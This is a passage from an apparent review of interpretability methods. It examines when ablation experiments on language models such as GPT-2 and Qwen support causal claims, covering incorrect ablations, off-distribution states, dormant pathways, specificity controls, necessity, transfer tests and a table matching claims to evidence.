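Sometimes the researcher has ablated the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 Small. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs end to end, mixes them by multiplying by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The code set a head-sized block of numbers to zero after this mixing, so it removed a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. Huang compared this with a correct ablation, which sets the head's numbers to zero before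 the mixing. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects of the two ablations had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

A correct ablation can still leave part of the concept behind or remove something else with it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example in which most of an effect had little to do with the variable under study. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a false cue, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers and tested whether the computation behind the explanation was sensitive to which option the cue had named.

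In one model, a direction fitted to the cue predicted it with an R² of 0.95. Intervening along this direction had a larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matched geometry in all three runs. Many studies would stop at that comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the cue labels and fitted a direction in the same way. That direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not require the correct labels.

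A control of this kind can be too strict if the scrambled-label direction lies close to the real one, as some of Luo and colleagues' random-sign controls did. Even when the two are far apart, a failed control doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment has not shown that the network uses it.

### States that no input produces

An ablation changes one part of the stream and leaves the rest as it was, which may create a combination that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a hypothetical network whose normal states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

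Mean ablation is safe in this case because setting the first coordinate to its average of 0 keeps every state inside the disc. If the normal states formed a ring, mean ablation would be unsafe because it would move the state (1, 0) to the empty centre. Whether a replacement value is normal therefore also depends on the rest of the stream. Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention on real models, including adding mean differences and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All three produced states that differed from the normal ones.

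An unusual state does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. It can mislead if it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on all normal inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which three neurons add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. One of the neurons computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The normal states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. This neuron outputs zero for all four. The researchers then add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B states. The state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now assigns it to class A, as expected. But the whole score comes from the neuron that normally outputs zero, while the two neurons that usually signal class A remain at zero.

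Ablation can cause the same problem in this network. The third coordinate, h₃, is 1 in all four normal states, so it carries no information about the class. Setting it to zero makes the silent neuron output 1 for both class A states, which raises their scores from 0.25 and 0.5 to 1.25 and 1.5. The class B scores stay at zero. A researcher might conclude that h₃ carries information about class A, although on normal inputs it only helps keep the silent neuron switched off. Mean ablation would leave h₃ at 1 and change nothing.

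A hidden pathway matters if the claim is about how the intact network works, because an effect that passes through a pathway the intact network never uses is no evidence for such a claim. It may not matter if the aim is only to stop a model from behaving in a certain way. Even then, a hidden pathway is a risk because it can change the output in some contexts and not in others. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a context signal, and the intervention that led to class A in one context leads to an unrelated class C in another, which a researcher who tested only the first context would not notice.

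### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a direction can appear to carry a signal that the network sends by another route. Their toy network takes a number x and stores (x, 0, x) in three hidden units. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third unit carries the signal.

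Makelov and colleagues swapped values between inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to directional ablation. For x = 4, it gives:

| Direction ablated | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0, 4) | 4 |
| First unit, (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | 4 |
| Second unit, (0, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 4) | 4 |
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second combined, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (2, −2, 4) | 0 |

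Ablating the first or second unit alone has no effect, but ablating the direction halfway between them reduces the output to zero, just as ablating the third unit does. Ablating this direction subtracts part of the first unit's signal from the second unit, which contributes to the output. This changes the second unit to −2, which cancels the third.

The same numbers can also be described as erasure. The first two units hold (4, 0), which is the sum of (2, 2) and (2, −2). Through the output weights, (2, 2) contributes 4 and (2, −2) contributes −4, so they cancel. On this description, the ablation removes one of two opposed signals and leaves the other. Makelov and colleagues accept that the descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they doubt that trained networks contain many pairs of strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Their best evidence is that they could still find such directions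 in a language model's MLP layer after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, where training can't have created an opposed pair.

To look for the effect in a real model, they used the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small and trained directions to make the model prefer the wrong name. They trained one in the hidden activations of an MLP layer that seems to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the margin between the right and wrong names disappeared when they swapped values between prompts. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

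| What they swapped | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the direction's effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole layer helped the model slightly. In the residual stream, the effect was similar in all three cases. The MLP layer's 3,072 activations feed into a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on anything later. The researchers found no direction in the stream that leaves every later component unaffected, so they had to define the part without effect by the three name movers alone. Directional ablation is therefore less prone to this problem in the residual stream than inside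 an MLP layer, but the problem can still occur there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these effects are facts about the geometry of representations, not illusions. They apply the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a component that doesn't affect the output, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this direction retains only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the genuine direction.

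The objection is correct for the toy network, and could be made stronger. By the same calculation, the misleading direction retains 40% of its effect, so it does better on the test than the genuine one. But the percentages are low partly because the remaining vectors are shorter than 1. When rescaled to length 1, both retain their full effect, because the network has a single output and only one direction affects it. The toy network is therefore too small for this test to separate good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP layer writes to 768 dimensions, so the test should be better able to separate them there.

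Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it doesn't change the prediction by itself, since three components that each removed nearly half of the margin would together reverse the prediction. That is a fair defence of their measure, but it doesn't show how often dormant pathways mislead researchers in practice.

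In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention that pushed the activations outside their normal range could switch the pathways on. Because the researchers could turn the pathways off, they knew which interventions depended on them. They used two tasks, verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she".

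Checking that the altered stream is close to states that occur normally is a natural safeguard, but it did worse than chance on the pronoun task. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to leave the stream closer to normal states than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

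Their alternative check forces each neuron in later layers to stay within its range on normal prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of any standard kind lost more than a typical normal margin. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had barred from using the most obvious directions. On verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successes failed the check.

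These results favour Wu and colleagues on how common the problem is in ordinary use, and Makelov and colleagues on what a determined search can find. The reassurance is limited because, among successes that relied on planted pathways, the check caught at most 2.6% where every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. It caught 80% to 94% where single neurons showed unusual activity. Liu and Chen swapped or added activations rather than ablating them, so the rate for ablation could differ.

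### Losses on other tasks

Even if the network works normally after an ablation, the loss may not be specific to the behaviour of interest. Huang tested this with a copying task. GPT-2 Small saw four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to select the five heads whose ablation did the most damage and another 100 to measure their effect. On the new examples, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, reducing its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads had as large an effect as the selected five.

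The heads clearly matter for copying, but they might matter for every task. Huang therefore also measured their effect on addition problems and subtracted it from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so about two-thirds of the damage to copying also appeared in arithmetic. About 8% of the random draws had at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001).

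GPT-2 Small answered none of the addition problems correctly before the ablation, so its accuracy could not fall. A researcher who measured only accuracy could have wrongly reported that the heads affect copying but not arithmetic.

But a task the model can't do is a poor control even with a finer measure. The correct sums had an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%. A drop from there doesn't necessarily mean the model lost arithmetic ability, because it may have had none. The experiment shows that the heads affect more than copying, but a better test of specificity would use other tasks that the intact model does well.

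### Necessary on average and for one input

A direction is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour doesn't occur without it, and sufficient if supplying it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests necessity, while adding or swapping a direction tests sufficiency. If either of two heads can supply the plural signal, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. One head can therefore supply the whole signal in the intact network and still not be necessary, because the other takes over when it is ablated. If the model requires both heads, each is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

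In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for stricter causal language and distinguish three kinds of claim. An association links two things, as when a probe predicts grammatical number from the stream. An interventional claim describes the average effect of changing the stream over some set of prompts. A counterfactual claim describes what would have happened on a single input, for example that the model would have written "is" for a particular sentence if the direction had been missing. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence for one kind of claim doesn't justify the next, and that interpretability papers often blur the difference. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That share is a rough estimate, because they inferred the strength of each claim largely from verbs such as "encodes", which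 some researchers may use loosely.

In the first test of Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions, ablation more than halved the number of questions, but the direction was necessary for only 14 of the original 21. The model still asked the other seven, and on two further requests ablation caused it to ask a question it had not asked before. The direction is therefore not necessary for every clarifying question, even though ablating it has a large average effect.

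Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for ablation. A researcher can run the same network on the same sentence with and without a direction, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. If nothing in the runs is random, comparing them gives the exact effect of that ablation on that input.

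Whether a head is necessary can depend on what else the researcher holds fixed. In the earlier example of anti-erasure, removing a head lowers the correct token's logit by 0.6 if the later neuron can respond, and by 2 if the researcher holds the neuron's output at its normal value. Both are answers to the question of what would have happened without the head. If the correct token leads by 1 logit and no other logit changes, the head is necessary only when the neuron's output is held fixed. Joshi and colleagues are right that researchers who call a component necessary need to state which sense they mean.

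A counterfactual about a concept is even harder to evaluate. A researcher can compute what the model does without the direction, but can't directly compute what it would have done if it had not represented the subject as plural. The two are the same only if the direction is the model's representation of number, which is what the researcher is trying to show.

### From necessity to representation

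A part can be necessary for one behaviour without representing anything about it, as Jonas and Kording (2017) show in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the processor used in an early Atari games console and removed its transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference when removed, 1,560 were needed for all three games, and some of the rest were needed for only one.

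A researcher removes a single transistor, and of the three games only Donkey Kong fails to start. The rest of the processor works well enough to start the other two, so the loss is specific. No backup takes over, and Donkey Kong fails every time, so the transistor is necessary for it. The argument's premises all hold, at least as far as these three games can test them, and so does its first conclusion. But the transistor is not specific to Donkey Kong. It is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds numbers, which this game needs and the other two don't. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and expect that it would not generalise to other games.

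The comparison may be unfair to ablation studies of networks, because researchers usually ablate a direction that separates examples of a concept, while Jonas and Kording removed transistors without any prior reason to connect them with a game. That prior evidence makes a connection more likely. But a transistor whose activity differs between games, and whose removal stops only Donkey Kong, would still not be a Donkey Kong transistor, since its activity can differ simply because the games call for different operations.

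The other reason is that engineers build processors from general-purpose parts, whereas training might produce parts that serve one purpose. That is possible, and Han and colleagues' separation of language from reasoning across 46 tasks is better evidence for it than three games could be. The processor example shows only that a specific loss isn't enough to establish that a part serves one purpose. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the processor had been repeating a single operation, such as the same sum. For a language model, this would mean testing tasks that differ only in the operation they require.

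Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did something close to this with attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included arithmetic, comparing numbers and calculating times and dates. Quirke applied four tests:

- necessity: ablating the head harms the task
- decodability: a probe can read information about the task from the head's output
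- reversal: restoring the head's normal output on the same prompt repairs the damage
- transfer: moving the head's output to a different prompt also moves the computation

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 nats on clock-time tasks and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when it was restored only while the model produced the answer. Probes could also decode task information from the selected heads. One possible interpretation is that the leading head provides the signal that determines which operation the model performs.

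Quirke then took the head's output from a prompt that asked the model to add times and inserted it in a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. As a control, Quirke inserted the output from another subtraction prompt, which raised it by 1.338 nats. The head had therefore carried over something general about the prompt, and nothing specific to addition. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition. Quirke's main comparison lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, and none of them passed the transfer test.

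Reversing an ablation adds less evidence than it seems to, because restoring exactly what the researcher removed should repair the damage whatever the head's output means. Reversal is useful because it shows when the model depends on the head, as in the difference between 82% and 6%.

A failed transfer is also weak evidence that a head doesn't represent an operation. The subtraction prompt still contains its own instruction, so a head could represent "add" but have its effect outweighed by other heads that process that instruction. Quirke's check supports this concern. A direction known to carry a task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. The method did override an instruction in a small model trained for the purpose, but only in one of three training runs. Quirke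 therefore doesn't claim that the heads lack a transferable representation. Quirke also completed the full test for only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task.

Transfer is still the most useful addition to an ablation study, because it tests a prediction that ablation can't. If a direction represents grammatical number, moving its plural value to a singular sentence should change later pronouns as well as the verb. A part that the model merely needs, like the transistor, would not have this effect. Quirke also tried this with a direction in Qwen that separated addition from subtraction in problems such as (a + b) × c. Probes could read the operation easily, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. One way, it barely changed the output, so we can conclude little from those 32 attempts.

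### Claims and the evidence they need

The table lists claims about a direction v from weakest to strongest. From the second row on, the evidence is cumulative. To claim the opposite, that v plays no part in a behaviour, a researcher must confirm that the intact network shows the behaviour and that the ablation is complete, and must test for backups.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What else could explain the result |
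|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept along v | v separates new examples that differ only in the concept | Leftover information that the network doesn't use |
| Ablating v changes the behaviour | A larger change on new prompts than from control directions that remove as much, including some fitted to scrambled labels | A general disturbance, or a method that finds effective directions whatever the labels |
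| The change is specific to the behaviour | Little change on many other tasks that the intact network performs well, on a measure with room to fall | A control task the network already fails, or too few tasks |
| v is necessary for the behaviour on these prompts | Results for each prompt, under several replacement values, with a statement of which later components can respond | An average that hides exceptions, or a replacement value that does its own damage |
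| The intact network uses v for the behaviour | Known components that write and read v, and a loss that remains when later activity stays within normal patterns | A hidden or dormant pathway |
| v carries the concept | Moving v's value between prompts changes several behaviours that depend on the concept, and does so more than matched controls | Transfer of one answer, or of general context |
| v is how the network represents the concept | Ablating v removes every tested behaviour that depends on the concept, in varied contexts, and no other direction carries it | Other directions, or a different representation in untested contexts |
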